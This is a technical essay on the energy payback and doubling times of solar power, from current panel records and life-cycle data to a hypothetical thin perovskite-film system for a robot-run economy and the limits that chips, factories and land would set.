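Martin Green's research group at the University of New South Wales has published tables of record efficiencies since 1993. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) describes the latest edition, which includes most of the records below.

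| Device | Area | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon cell | 140 cm² | 28.1% |
| Silicon module | 1.9 m² | 26.4% |
| Perovskite cell | 0.05 cm² | 28.0% |
| Perovskite module | 0.72 m² | 19.3% |
| Silicon–perovskite cell, small | 1 cm² | 35.2% |
| Silicon–perovskite cell, large | 261 cm² | 34.3% |
| Silicon–perovskite module, small | 0.17 m² | 31.4% |
| Silicon–perovskite module, large | 1.7 m² | 29.4% |
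| Three-junction module | 0.08 m² | 34.4% |

LONGi has since raised the record for silicon–perovskite cells to 35.5 percent. Efficiency usually falls as devices get larger, because a flawless layer is harder to make over a wide area and modules lose light in the gaps between cells and around the edges. This effect is strongest for perovskites used alone, whose best cell nearly matches silicon but covers only 0.05 square centimetres. The three-junction module uses cells that their manufacturer first developed for spacecraft (Fraunhofer ISE's *World's Most Efficient Solar Module* (2026)).

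Higher efficiency alone would shorten payback times only moderately. Replacing a 25 percent module with the 29.4 percent silicon–perovskite module would cut the payback time by 15 percent, and a module at the 43 percent limit would cut it by 42 percent, if all three took the same energy to make. Any larger cut has to come from the other two terms in the payback formula, sunlight and embodied energy, and only a better site provides more sunlight.

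### Panels and plants on equal terms

Blankenship and colleagues compared panels with plants by converting the panels' electricity to hydrogen. They chose that reaction partly because it requires almost the same minimum energy per electron as photosynthesis, 1.23 eV compared with 1.24 eV. They measured the energy in both products by the heat released when they burn. On this basis, the panels of 2011 stored at least ten times as much of a year's sunlight as a typical crop.

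Over short periods, the panels were only 2 or 3 times as efficient as the best photosynthesis. Their lead is larger over a year, because crops and algae then store a much smaller fraction of the light than they do at their fastest, while a panel is nearly as efficient over a year as at its peak.

The gap is wider when the calculation uses 2026 modules. The table uses the original assumptions about year-round output and electrolyser efficiency, and the low end of each range includes a 30 percent loss from a voltage mismatch between the panels and the electrolyser.

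| | 2011 module (18%) | 2026 commercial module (25%) | 2026 large silicon–perovskite module (29.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight stored as hydrogen | 10–14% | 13–19% | 16–22% |
| Compared with crops over a year (1%) | 10–14 times | 13–19 times | 16–22 times |
| Compared with microalgae over a year (3%) | 3.2–4.6 times | 4.4–6.3 times | 5.2–7.4 times |
| Compared with C4 crops in rapid growth (4.3%) | 2.2–3.2 times | 3.1–4.4 times | 3.6–5.2 times |
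| Compared with microalgae at their best (5–7%) | 1.4–2.7 times | 1.9–3.8 times | 2.2–4.5 times |

The upper end of each range for panels is more realistic, because power electronics can match the voltages while wasting only a few percent of the energy. So a commercial panel now stores about four times as much energy as a C4 crop growing at its fastest.

*Shedding Light on Solar Fuel Efficiencies* (2011), a reply published in *Science* two months after the original paper, agrees that careful analysis of each system's limits is useful. It objects to judging the systems by a single figure of merit, because this could leave out important considerations, lead to picking winners too early and discourage research in promising areas. The original paper had partly anticipated this objection by stating that it considered only conversion efficiency, and that a full comparison would also have to include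 land, water, capital, storage and waste. It also noted that plants make complex organic compounds and copy themselves, which no solar panel can do.

The objection is strong if the aim is to choose a technology. Hydrogen is a simpler product than biomass, and turning it into food or plastic would take more energy and equipment. The comparison also leaves out the energy needed to make the panels and the electrolyser, whereas a plant's efficiency already accounts for the sugar it used to build itself. Counting that manufacturing energy lowers the stored share only from 19 to about 18 percent for a panel that lasts 20 years and has an energy payback time of one year.

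Embodied energy matters far more for a fast-growing system, because the system must supply that energy again with every doubling. The loss in making hydrogen matters less, since factories can use most of the electricity directly.

### What goes into a panel's embodied energy

Analysts estimate embodied energy with life-cycle assessment, a method that adds up the materials, energy and emissions of a product from mining to disposal. A group of researchers in the International Energy Agency's solar programme produces the international reference work for solar power. Members of the group calculated the payback times of typical rooftop systems in Europe (Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*). They counted the panels, cables, mounting structure, inverter (which converts the panels' direct current to the alternating current of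 the grid), installation, maintenance and dismantling. They assumed panels last 30 years and inverters 15, so each system needs two inverters.

A furnace turns quartz into raw silicon, which chemical plants refine into extremely pure polysilicon. Manufacturers melt the polysilicon, pull a single large crystal from the melt, and saw it into wafers 160 micrometres thick. Sawing and other losses use up another 60 micrometres per wafer, so a square metre of wafers takes about 510 grams of silicon, more than a quarter of which is lost as dust or scrap. The following estimates combine that weight with the energy use that Stucki and colleagues list for each step.

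| Step | Published electricity use | Electricity per m² of wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Making raw silicon from quartz | 12 kWh per kg | 6 kWh |
| Refining it to polysilicon | 52.3 kWh per kg | 27 kWh |
| Growing the crystal | 13.5 kWh per kg | 7 kWh |
| Sawing wafers | 2.7 kWh per m² | 3 kWh |
| Making cells | 9.7 kWh per m² | 10 kWh |
| Assembling the panel | 3.6 kWh per m² | 4 kWh |
| Total | | about 56 kWh |

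Refining also takes about 6 kWh of heat per square metre. A European rooftop panel in the same study generates about 204 kWh per square metre a year, so it takes roughly 100 days to generate the electricity used in these steps.

The rest of the embodied energy is in the other materials and equipment. Each square metre of panel has about 8 kilograms of glass, which is melted from sand, and usually an aluminium frame, which takes far more energy per kilogram to make. The mounting, cables and inverters add more. Carbon emissions give a rough idea of how the total divides between the panel and everything else. In the 2024 data, the panel accounted for 20.2 of the 35.8 grams of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour generated, or 56 percent. Making the silicon thinner therefore reduces only part of the total.

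Payback times have still fallen quickly. The 2015 meta-analysis found an average of 4.1 years for monocrystalline silicon, and Stucki and colleagues found 1.0 year at a site with a fifth less sunlight. Adjusted for sunlight, payback times fell about fivefold. Module efficiency rose from 13.0 to 20.9 percent, which explains a factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of about 3.3 must come mostly from lower embodied energy, although differences in accounting could explain some of it.

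The newest factory data, from July 2026, are in *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026), which pools 83 assessments of factories that make silicon, wafers, cells or modules. The factories represent about 29 percent of the world's production capacity for polysilicon, but only 7 percent for cells. Matthias Stucki, one of the researchers, told pv magazine that sawing with thinner diamond wires now wastes less silicon (*IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments*, 2026). Wafers are also thinner, and factories melt down and reuse more of the offcuts from each crystal.

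Emissions have fallen with these changes. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) reports 19.7 grams of greenhouse gas per kilowatt-hour for a rooftop system in central Europe, 45 percent less than in the 2024 data. Embodied energy probably fell by less. The new data come from companies bidding for French solar contracts, which favour low-emission panels. A factory can cut its emissions by switching to hydropower without using less energy. The two studies also used different background databases and system sizes.

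One figure that rose is the electricity used to make cells. Stucki lists 16.6 to 19.9 kWh per square metre for TOPCon cells, the type that now dominates the market, compared with 9.7 kWh for cells in the 2024 data. The higher figure comes from a study of manufacturing costs in 2018, so it may be out of date. Using it would raise the 56 kWh total to between 63 and 66 kWh. Götz and colleagues also warn that their data cover different years, and that assumptions about electricity sources, sawing losses and recycling rates add uncertainty.

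### Current payback times

Recent studies put the payback time of a new solar installation at between half a year and a little over a year.

| Study | System | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Stucki and colleagues | Monocrystalline silicon, European rooftop | 1.0 year |
| Stucki and colleagues | Cadmium telluride thin film, European rooftop | 0.8 years |
| NLR | Silicon, large solar farm in Kansas | 0.6 years |
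| NLR | Silicon, range across US sites and suppliers | 0.5–1.2 years |
| Philipps and Warmuth | Typical system, varies with location | about 1 year |

The American figures come from *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024), by NLR, the US national laboratory formerly known as NREL. Its researchers modelled solar farms with panels that turn to follow the sun, as most American solar capacity does. They paired panels from low-carbon suppliers with sunny Phoenix and panels from high-carbon suppliers with cloudy Seattle, so the range combines the effects of sunlight, manufacturing and the local grid.

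Cadmium telluride has a shorter energy payback time than silicon, as it did in the 2015 meta-analysis. Its modules were less efficient, at 18.4 percent compared with 20.9 percent for silicon, but they need no silicon wafers.

### Primary energy and delivered electricity

All the payback times above are based on primary energy, which is energy as it occurs in nature, in coal, gas or uranium. A fossil-fuelled power station turns well under half of its fuel's energy into electricity, so one unit of electricity counts as two, three or more units of primary energy. Analysts apply this conversion to both the electricity used to make a panel and the electricity it generates.

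Suppose that making a panel takes an amount x of electricity and an amount h of heat from fuel, and that the panel generates O units of electricity a year. If power stations turn a fraction k of their fuel into electricity, the primary energy used to make the panel is x/k + h, and a year's output is worth O/k. The payback time is therefore

primary payback = (x/k + h) / (O/k) = (x + k × h) / O

A system that runs only on its panels has no fuel to burn, so it has to produce the heat from electricity. If one unit of electricity replaces one unit of heat, the payback time becomes

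delivered payback = (x + h) / O

The two methods agree if manufacturing uses only electricity. Otherwise, the primary method counts each unit of heat as only k units of electricity, and the payback time comes out too short. For example, a panel might take 600 MJ of electricity and 600 MJ of heat to make, and generate 1,200 MJ of electricity a year. Its delivered payback time is one year, but its primary payback time is 0.7 years if k is 0.4.

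The silicon system studied by Stucki and colleagues uses 0.44 MJ of fossil energy for each kilowatt-hour (3.6 MJ) it generates over its life. That is 12 percent of its output, so over 30 years it uses as much fossil energy as it generates in 3.7 years. The published payback time is only 1.0 year because the calculation converts the system's output to primary energy as well.

The delivered payback time would be about 1.0 year if all the fuel had gone to making electricity, and 3.7 years if all of it had supplied heat. If three-quarters of the fuel had gone to electricity, it would be about 1.7 years. The estimate is rough, because electricity doesn't always replace fuel one for one. Heat pumps need less electricity than the heat they supply, while replacing coke in a blast furnace with hydrogen made by electrolysis takes more.

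Stucki and colleagues also count only non-renewable energy. This makes sense for measuring how much fossil fuel and uranium solar panels save, but it is misleading for a self-sufficient system. If a factory switched entirely to solar power, the non-renewable payback time of its panels would fall towards zero, but making each panel would take as much energy as before. The delivered payback time is therefore the one to use for the solar-limited doubling time.

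### How much of its output a growing solar industry uses

By the payback formula, the fraction of a fleet's output used to make new panels equals the fleet's growth rate times its payback time T. The formula uses the continuous growth rate, so annual growth of 27 percent corresponds to 0.24 per year.

The table gives the fraction for four payback times: the NLR figure for Kansas, one year (typical of European studies), a delivered payback time of 1.57 years, and 4.1 years from the 2015 meta-analysis.

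| Growth per year | T = 0.6 years | T = 1.0 year | T = 1.57 years | T = 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 10% | 15% | 39% |
| 27% (recent market growth) | 14% | 24% | 38% | 98% |
| 50% | 24% | 41% | 64% | 166% |
| 100% | 42% | 69% | 109% | 284% |
| Growth at which the fleet uses all its output | 429% | 172% | 89% | 28% |

The last column fits the industry's history. With a payback time of 4.1 years, a fleet that grows by more than 28 percent a year uses more energy than it generates. Solar capacity grew faster than that in the 2000s, and the Stanford study found that the industry was probably a net consumer of energy for much of that time.

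Today's industry generates much more energy than it needs to expand, whether payback is measured in primary or delivered energy. At 27 percent growth, expansion uses between a seventh and three-eighths of its output. The delivered payback time matters most when growth is much faster. A fleet with a delivered payback time of 1.57 years would need 9 percent more energy than it generated to double every year, and the difference would have to come from another source. Judged by a primary payback time of one year, the same fleet would seem to have almost a third of its output to spare.

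### An American economy running on solar panels

Making solar panels takes glassworks, silicon refineries and machine tools, which take steel and more machinery to build. Economists can trace these links with input-output tables, which record how much each sector of an economy buys from every other sector. From these purchases and each sector's stock of equipment, they can calculate the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow if it reinvested all its output.

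A 2026 calculation applies this method to the US government's tables for 2017. It assumes that robots and computers have replaced all human labour, that factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and that equipment used only to serve workers is no longer needed. One version keeps today's fuels. The other replaces fossil fuels with electricity and generates all of it with large solar farms.

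Each sector has its own payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough of the sector's output to replace itself, including the output that suppliers use in the process.

| Sector | Payback time, today's fuels | Payback time, all-electric and solar |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.082 years (30 days) | 1.57 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 years (41 days) | 0.011 years (4 days) |
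| Machine tools | 0.079 years (29 days) | 0.079 years (29 days) |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 years (18 days) | 0.053 years (19 days) |
| Computing | 0.028 years (10 days) | 0.028 years (10 days) |
| **Whole economy** | | |
| Maximum growth rate | 1.15 per year | 0.48 per year |
| Doubling time | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |

Switching to solar power makes the power sector's payback time 19 times as long. A gas-fired power station is compact and burns fuel extracted by another sector, so within weeks it generates as much electricity as its construction used. A solar farm needs no fuel, but its collectors must cover a large area to gather the same power. The solar payback time of 1.57 years, which counts delivered electricity, is close to the rough 1.7 years that life-cycle data give for a European rooftop. The two estimates use very different methods, but their agreement is partly luck, because American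 solar farms usually get more sun.

On its own, a payback time of 1.57 years would allow a growth rate of 0.64 per year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. The economy as a whole grows more slowly, at 0.48 per year, because it must also build more factories, mines and machines, which use electricity but don't generate any.

In the version of the calculation with today's fuels, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 per year. The slowest sectors would then be those that make machine tools, steel and other capital goods. Energy is thus a moderate constraint on an economy that burns fossil fuels, but by far the tightest constraint on one that relies on today's solar panels. A fully automated economy could grow faster at first by burning fossil fuels, but it would emit enormous amounts of carbon dioxide.

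These growth rates are upper limits, since no real economy reinvests everything it makes or has robots that can do every job. The tables also record purchases in dollars, so each sector's payback time reflects 2017 prices and an average over many different products. Even so, solar panels would probably still be the slowest sector in the solar version, because their payback time is about 20 times that of machine tools. If panels had a payback time of days, machine making would limit growth instead.

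## How short a panel's payback time could become

Most of a modern solar panel's weight is glass and metal, which protect the silicon outdoors for 25 years or more. A fast-growing system gains little from that durability. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that if an economy doubled every year, it would grow more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine would be a negligible part of the total stock for nearly all of that time, so cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would be better.

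A 2026 design, which nobody has built, applies this reasoning to a complete solar power system for an economy in which robots do the work. Every part is as light as its job allows and has to last only a year. In theory, the panels would take just over a day to generate the energy used to make them. The whole system, including cables, batteries, a long power line and the factories that make all of these, could double in about two weeks.

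### A film instead of a panel

The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over a field. It contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared, and each captures about 99 percent of the light it can use. A square metre of the film weighs about 100 grams, a hundredth as much as a glass-covered panel.

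| Part of the film | Mass (g per m²) | Energy to make it (MJ per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Three plastic layers | 67.8 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| Two perovskite layers | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| Contacts and other electrical layers | 5.9 | 0.17 |
| Scratch-resistant silica coating | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| Steel staples | 11.0 | 0.14 |
| Forming and bonding the film | – | 0.32 |
| **Total** | **99.5** | **4.08** |

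Only 7 percent of the embodied energy goes into the perovskite that generates the current. Almost half goes into plastic, and most of the rest goes into the barriers that keep water away from the perovskite.

The designer assumes an efficiency of 25 percent at a site with average sunlight of 200 W per square metre. Dust, heat and wiring losses reduce the output to 80 percent of the rated figure, so the film delivers

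200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 W per square metre

averaged over day and night. That is 3.46 MJ a day. Dividing 4.08 MJ by this gives a payback time of 1.2 days, and a doubling time of about 20 hours if films could make films and nothing else took energy.

This is slightly shorter than the payback time of a thin leaf. The table compares the two at the same 200 W site. The leaf is the one from the sugar budget, which weighs 50 grams per square metre and has a payback time of a few days.

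| | Thin leaf | Perovskite film |
|---|---|---|
| Mass per m² | 50 g | 100 g |
| Energy to make a kilogram | 21 MJ | 41 MJ |
| Energy to make a square metre | 1.06 MJ | 4.08 MJ |
| Share of sunlight delivered | 2–4%, as sugar | 20%, as electricity |
| Energy delivered per m² per day | 0.35–0.69 MJ | 3.46 MJ |
| Payback time | 1.5–3.1 days | 1.2 days |

The film delivers five to ten times as much energy as the leaf and takes about four times as much energy to make. Its payback time is close to the leaf's mainly because it is nearly as thin.

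The comparison favours the film in one respect, because the design takes the carbon for its plastic from oil, gas or coal, while a leaf gets its carbon from carbon dioxide. Burning a kilogram of polyethylene releases about 46 MJ, but the design allows only 28 MJ to make a kilogram, so part of the energy in the plastic must come from the fossil fuel. A system that ran on sunlight alone would have to supply that energy too. If making plastic from carbon dioxide and water took twice the energy the plastic contains, the film would take about 8.4 MJ per square metre to make. Its payback time would then be 2.4 days, in the middle of the leaf's range.

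### Cables, batteries and power lines

A leaf uses its sugar on the spot or sends it a short way down a stem. Factories need high-voltage electricity, often at night and often far from the panels, and the equipment for this takes more energy to make than the film does.

**Collection.** The designer divides the field into one-hectare blocks. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each block, and the converter raises the voltage for transmission. Cables and converters have to handle the noon current, although they carry much less on average. The cables add 0.51 MJ per square metre of film and the converter adds 1.43 MJ, most of it in the copper windings and iron core. Modern converters often use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a system that doubles in weeks. The designer uses ordinary silicon instead, which makes the core about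 2.7 times heavier. With cables and converters included, the payback time is 1.7 days.

**Transmission.** Aluminium wires on steel towers carry the power at 500 kilovolts above and below ground potential. A higher voltage needs less current and so less aluminium, but taller towers, and the total changes little near 500 kilovolts. Building the line takes 0.44 MJ per kilowatt per kilometre, so a 1,000 km line takes 0.44 MJ per watt, more than four times as much as the film that generates it. The line also loses about a tenth of the power.

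Those figures are for a line carrying a steady current. Panels without batteries deliver nothing at night and the most at noon, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. If output follows half a sine wave over a 12-hour day, the average of the squared current is π²/4, or about 2.5, times the square of the average current. The line then needs about 2.5 times as much conductor to keep its losses the same as with a steady current.

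A battery tends to take several times as much energy to make as it can store. Chemical bonds limit how much energy it can hold per kilogram, and making its materials takes a lot of energy because such bonds must be broken and formed. Designers can get around this by storing the energy in iron ore, which needs almost no processing. Charging an iron-air battery turns the ore into metallic iron, and discharging it lets the iron rust again in air.

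Iron-air batteries return only about 55 percent of the electricity put into them. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 percent, but they contain about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored. Making an iron-air battery takes 3.8 MJ for each megajoule it can deliver per cycle. The largest part, 1.44 MJ, goes into the first charge. Turning ore into iron takes three electrons per atom, but each later cycle moves only two, so the battery never returns the energy used for the third.

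Batteries for about 12 hours of supply add 1.9 days to the payback time. The field also needs about 35 percent more film to make up for the losses.

| System | Energy to make it (MJ per watt delivered) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Film alone | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Film and cables | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| Film, cables and converters | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| The same, with batteries | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| With a 1,000 km line, no batteries | 1.06 | 12.3 |
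| With a 1,000 km line and batteries | 0.90 | 10.4 |
| With a 3,000 km line and batteries | 2.45 | 28.4 |

Batteries lengthen the payback time over short distances but shorten it over a distance of 1,000 km, because a steady current needs less aluminium, which saves more time than the batteries add. The two effects balance somewhere between 500 and 1,000 km.

In the system with batteries and a 1,000 km line, the film accounts for 17 percent of the embodied energy, the batteries for 19 percent, and the cables, converters and line for 64 percent. A better film would shorten the payback time only slightly. Putting the factories next to the panels would shorten it far more, to 4.3 days, because the system would not need the line.

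The design has twelve hours of battery storage, which covers a night but not a week of cloud. That is three times the four hours that one reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which estimates growth with present technology, called far too little for a reliable solar supply. Making a battery takes 3.8 times the energy it holds, so each extra day of storage adds 3.8 days to the payback time. Factories could shut down in dull weather instead, but idle factories take longer to make up for the energy used to build them.

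### Adding the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling time of 7.2 days if all the smelters and workshops the system would need already existed. They don't, so the system has to build them too.

We need two numbers for each process. The first is the energy it uses directly, expressed as days of payback. The second is k, the number of days a plant must run before its output embodies as much energy as the plant itself. For example, aluminium is separated from its ore by an electric current in a steel tank called a pot. A pot built to last a year, with its carbon blocks, steel shell, foundations and power supply, embodies about 2.6 million MJ. In that year it makes 810 tonnes of aluminium, which embody about 62 million MJ, so k is 2.6 / 62 of a year, or about 16 days.

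As with panel factories, growth at a rate g multiplies the energy of each process by 1 + g × k. Adding up all the processes gives

payback time including factories = T + M × g

Here T is the payback time without factories, and M is the sum over all processes of direct payback time multiplied by k. The table below lists the main entries for the system with batteries and a 1,000 km line. Because of rounding, the products differ slightly from the first two columns multiplied together.

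| Process | Direct payback (days) | k (days) | Product (days²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46.1 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 28.9 |
| Making silicon power devices | 0.12 | 151 | 17.3 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 7.9 |
| Making the battery catalyst | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 |
| Delivery vehicles | 0.18 | 38 | 6.6 |
| Field robots | 0.03 | 242 | 6.0 |
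| Everything else | 6.3 | 5 | 33.7 |
| **Total** | **10.4** | **15** | **154** |

Silicon devices are an example of what ordinary payback studies miss. They account for about 1 percent of the direct energy but 11 percent of M, because the factories that make them are so elaborate relative to their output.

Growth is the reciprocal of the payback time, so g = 1 / (10.4 + 154g). Multiplying out gives

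10.4g + 154g² = 1

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is

g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = (−10.4 + 26.9) / 308 = 0.0536 per day

Dividing 0.693 by 0.0536 gives a doubling time of 12.9 days. At this growth rate, 10.4g is 0.56 and 154g² is 0.44, so 56 percent of the system's energy output goes to new panels, batteries and lines, and 44 percent goes to the factories that make them.

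| System | T (days) | M (days²) | Doubling time from T alone | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no batteries | 1.7 | 77 | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, batteries | 4.3 | 66 | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 | 443 | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, batteries | 10.4 | 154 | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

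Factories affect the doubling time most where the payback time is shortest. The on-site system without batteries has a payback time of 1.7 days, but factories make its doubling time more than five times as long and take about 82 percent of its output. Adding batteries makes the payback time two and a half times as long but lengthens the doubling time only slightly, partly because the factories can then run at night, so the system needs fewer of them.

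### Delays in the supply chain

Energy spent early is worth more to a growing system than energy spent late. If the system doubles every 13 days, a megajoule invested today could have grown into two by the time a part ordered today is installed 13 days from now. The part must therefore count as if it took twice the energy. In general, energy committed τ days before the system delivers power counts exp(g × τ) times over. Without factories, the growth rate then solves

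g × T × exp(g × τ) = 1

For the system with batteries and a 1,000 km line, the designer estimates an average delay of 2.4 days, which lengthens the doubling time from 7.2 to 8.7 days. Most of the delay is the day or two it takes to install the equipment and wait for the sun to rise. Refining copper and nickel electrically takes about a week, but those metals account for only about 4 percent of the energy used to make the system.

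Factories take longer to build. The designer allows two to three weeks for most of them and up to five weeks for the hottest, such as aluminium pots and porcelain kilns, whose linings crack if heated too fast. Together with the supply-chain delays, this gives the 9 to 23 days in the last column of the table.

Those figures are for mines, smelters and factories built side by side, with no delay between them. In practice, materials spend time in transit, in queues and in warehouses. They pass through two or three such steps between the mine and the field, so a ten-day delay at each step means spending energy 20 to 30 days earlier. Still, if every step took 12 extra days, the doubling time of all four systems would stay between about ten days and a month. Delay lengthens the doubling time less than its own length suggests because it slows the system's growth, and a slower-growing system loses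 less by waiting.

### Which assumptions matter

The film's durability is the least proven part of the design, but also one of the least important for its doubling time. Nobody has shown that a thin perovskite film can survive a year on open ground. Water, heat and ultraviolet light all damage perovskite, and a plastic film protects it less well than glass.

The design needs panels that are 25 percent efficient, which is close to what manufacturers have achieved and is the top of the 22 to 25 percent range its designer expects from modules with two perovskite layers. Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales reached 19.6 percent on a panel of 2.81 square metres and 23.5 percent on one measuring 30 by 30 centimetres. ChinaTechNews' *China's Perovskite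 Solar Farm Outperforms Silicon System in Industrial Test* (2026) reports 22 percent for a panel the size of a dining table. At 19.6 percent, the field would need more film, and the payback time with batteries and a 1,000 km line would rise from 10.4 to 10.9 days.

There is less evidence on lifetime. *LLM tools in the prediction of the stability of perovskite solar cells* (2025) reproduces measurements of two cells that spent 2021 to 2024 outdoors in Berlin. The researchers plotted them against hypothetical annual losses of 3 percent for summer and 9 percent for winter. A film that declined at those rates would easily meet the one-year target, but two laboratory cells are a small sample, and the film would be much larger and more exposed. The Dutch research organisation TNO and Fraunhofer ISE have since tested stacked cells for a year and found several ways in which they degrade, according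 to *One-year outdoor testing reveals degradation paths in perovskite tandem solar cells* (2026).

Accelerated indoor tests may miss some causes of failure. *Lessons from Chalcopyrites for Scaling Thin Film Perovskite Photovoltaic Technology* (2025) describes faults in an older thin-film technology that appeared outdoors but not in accelerated tests, such as moisture creeping in at the edge seals. Manufacturers used those findings to redesign their panels, which now carry warranties of 25 years or more. Perovskite developers still rely mostly on accelerated tests, but new field trials should help. Green Savers' *Novos painéis solares de perovskita começam a ser testados em condições reais* (2026) reports one that exposes panels to salt air, storms and strong ultraviolet light.

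Grass, mud and fallen leaves would shade parts of a film lying on the ground. Cells wired in series must all carry the same current, so brightly lit cells force current backwards through a shaded one. *Degradation Dynamics of Perovskite Solar Cells Under Fixed Reverse Current Injection* (2026) reports that damage to the shaded cell grows with the difference between the current it produces and the current of its neighbours, whether the shadow covers part of the cell or dims all of it.

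A short film life would matter less than it seems, however, because the film accounts for only about 1.8 of the 10.4 days of payback. If pieces of film failed at random after 30 days on average and everything else lasted, replacing them would take about 6 percent of the system's output, plus a little for the extra factories. The doubling time would rise from 13 to roughly 14 days. If the film lasted only three days, the doubling time would roughly double, to about four weeks. Robots would have to keep replacing the film, but the cables and lines could stay in place. A short film life would become a heavier burden only when growth stopped and all new film was used for replacement.

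The iron-based battery catalyst in the design has to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. If it fails, simpler catalysts could replace it, but the batteries would then return about 50 percent of the electricity stored in them instead of 55 percent, and the field would need slightly more film.

**Energy per kilogram.** The designer compared the energy industry uses to make each material with the thermodynamic minimum, the least energy any process could use to make it from its natural sources. At this minimum, the film would need 1.24 MJ per square metre, and the system with batteries and a 1,000 km line would have an energy payback time of 3.4 days. Present energy use is three to four times the minimum in every version of the system.

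Industry is unlikely to get that close. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy, and that ratio has hardly changed in decades. Getting closer takes more elaborate equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and the energy used to make that equipment matters a lot in a fast-growing system. The floor also applies only to these materials in these amounts. Thinner plastic layers or a line half as long would lower it.

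The designer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate the weight of the lightest factory that could perform each process for a year. Nobody has built factories like these. Relative to the energy in their output, most would be one to six times lighter than the equivalent American industry. Delivery vehicles would be 19 times lighter because the designer assumes they run around the clock. When the designer instead used the factories and suppliers of the 2017 American economy, the doubling time of the system with batteries and a 1,000 km line rose from 13 to 32 days. This is the most useful check on the estimate because it replaces the most speculative numbers with measured ones.

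**Robots.** The designer counts the energy used to build and run the machines that install the system, and it is small, but the number of machines is large. The design's installation times imply nearly 600 robot-hours for each megawatt of steady supply at the end of a 1,000 km line, more than half of them spent on the towers. Adding 18 million megawatts, roughly the world's present power use, within 16 days would take about 27 million robots working day and night. Mines and factories would need additional robots.

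The robots would also need AI that can do skilled physical work without supervision. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also control a robot, and that the hardware is not the obstacle. He calculates that, if such AI existed, a $30,000 robot working nonstop in place of one worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder's analyses show rapid industrial growth to be possible but objects that they provide very little information about how likely it is. Calculations of energy and mass can't settle the likelihood, because they give the fastest growth that physics and engineering allow and don't show whether anyone would build the system that fast.

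### Sectors slower than energy

A power system that doubles in two weeks needs a supply of machines that doubles equally fast. At today's production costs, Binder expects an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants to take closer to two years than one to double. If the film removed energy as the main limit, growth would speed up until the next slowest sector limited it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time of a fully automated economy that uses the best methods industry has ever used, including old ones that needed more labour and less machinery.

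Computer chips are a likely obstacle. The most advanced take about 90 days to pass through a factory, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* notes, however many factories there are. The work explains the effect with a simple model, in which an industry that could otherwise grow at a rate a has to wait τ days before its output becomes working equipment. Its growth rate then satisfies

g = a × exp(−g × τ)

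When the wait is short, g is close to a, but a long wait limits g so much that making the industry more productive raises it only a little.

The computing sector in the American tables has a payback time of about 10 days, so a is 0.1 per day. Without delays, it could double in a week. If all its inputs had to wait 90 days, the equation gives g = 0.0187 and a doubling time of 37 days. Halving the payback time to 5 days would only reduce the doubling time to 29 days. Shortening the wait to 30 days, the threefold reduction that *Part 3* allows for AI-run factories, would reduce it to about 20 days, which is still longer than the power system's 16 days. This calculation is rough because some inputs go in late in the process, but it shows why a shorter payback time for panels can stop mattering.

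A fast-growing system could reduce its need for advanced chips. The switches in solar converters are much simpler than processors, and robots could use older chips if their controllers did fewer calculations. Nobody has worked out how much these changes could reduce the need.

Machine tools might also speed up if they were smaller. One reader of *Part 3* had earlier estimated the doubling time of a machine shop that copies itself, and found that shrinking everything gave the largest gain. Most industrial processes run about N times faster if the machines are N times smaller, because tools and parts have less far to move. Some processes don't follow this rule, including those that use ovens and electric motors. With machines at a fifth of normal size, the reader estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The small machines could multiply first and then build full-sized ones. The reader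 called the analysis much cruder than *Part 3*, and it leaves out the chips, but five weeks is within a factor of about two of what the film-based power system could support.

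## What happens when the sunlit area is full

Every doubling time given so far assumes that each new collector covers empty, sunny ground. Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. A solar power system that already matched today's world energy use and doubled every 16 days would cover all of that land in under five months, and after that its power could barely grow.

Efficiency has a different effect before and after the land fills up. While land is free, the growth rate is η × S / e, so an inefficient collector can still spread quickly if it takes little energy to make. Once collectors cover the whole available area A, they deliver a power of

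P = η × S × A

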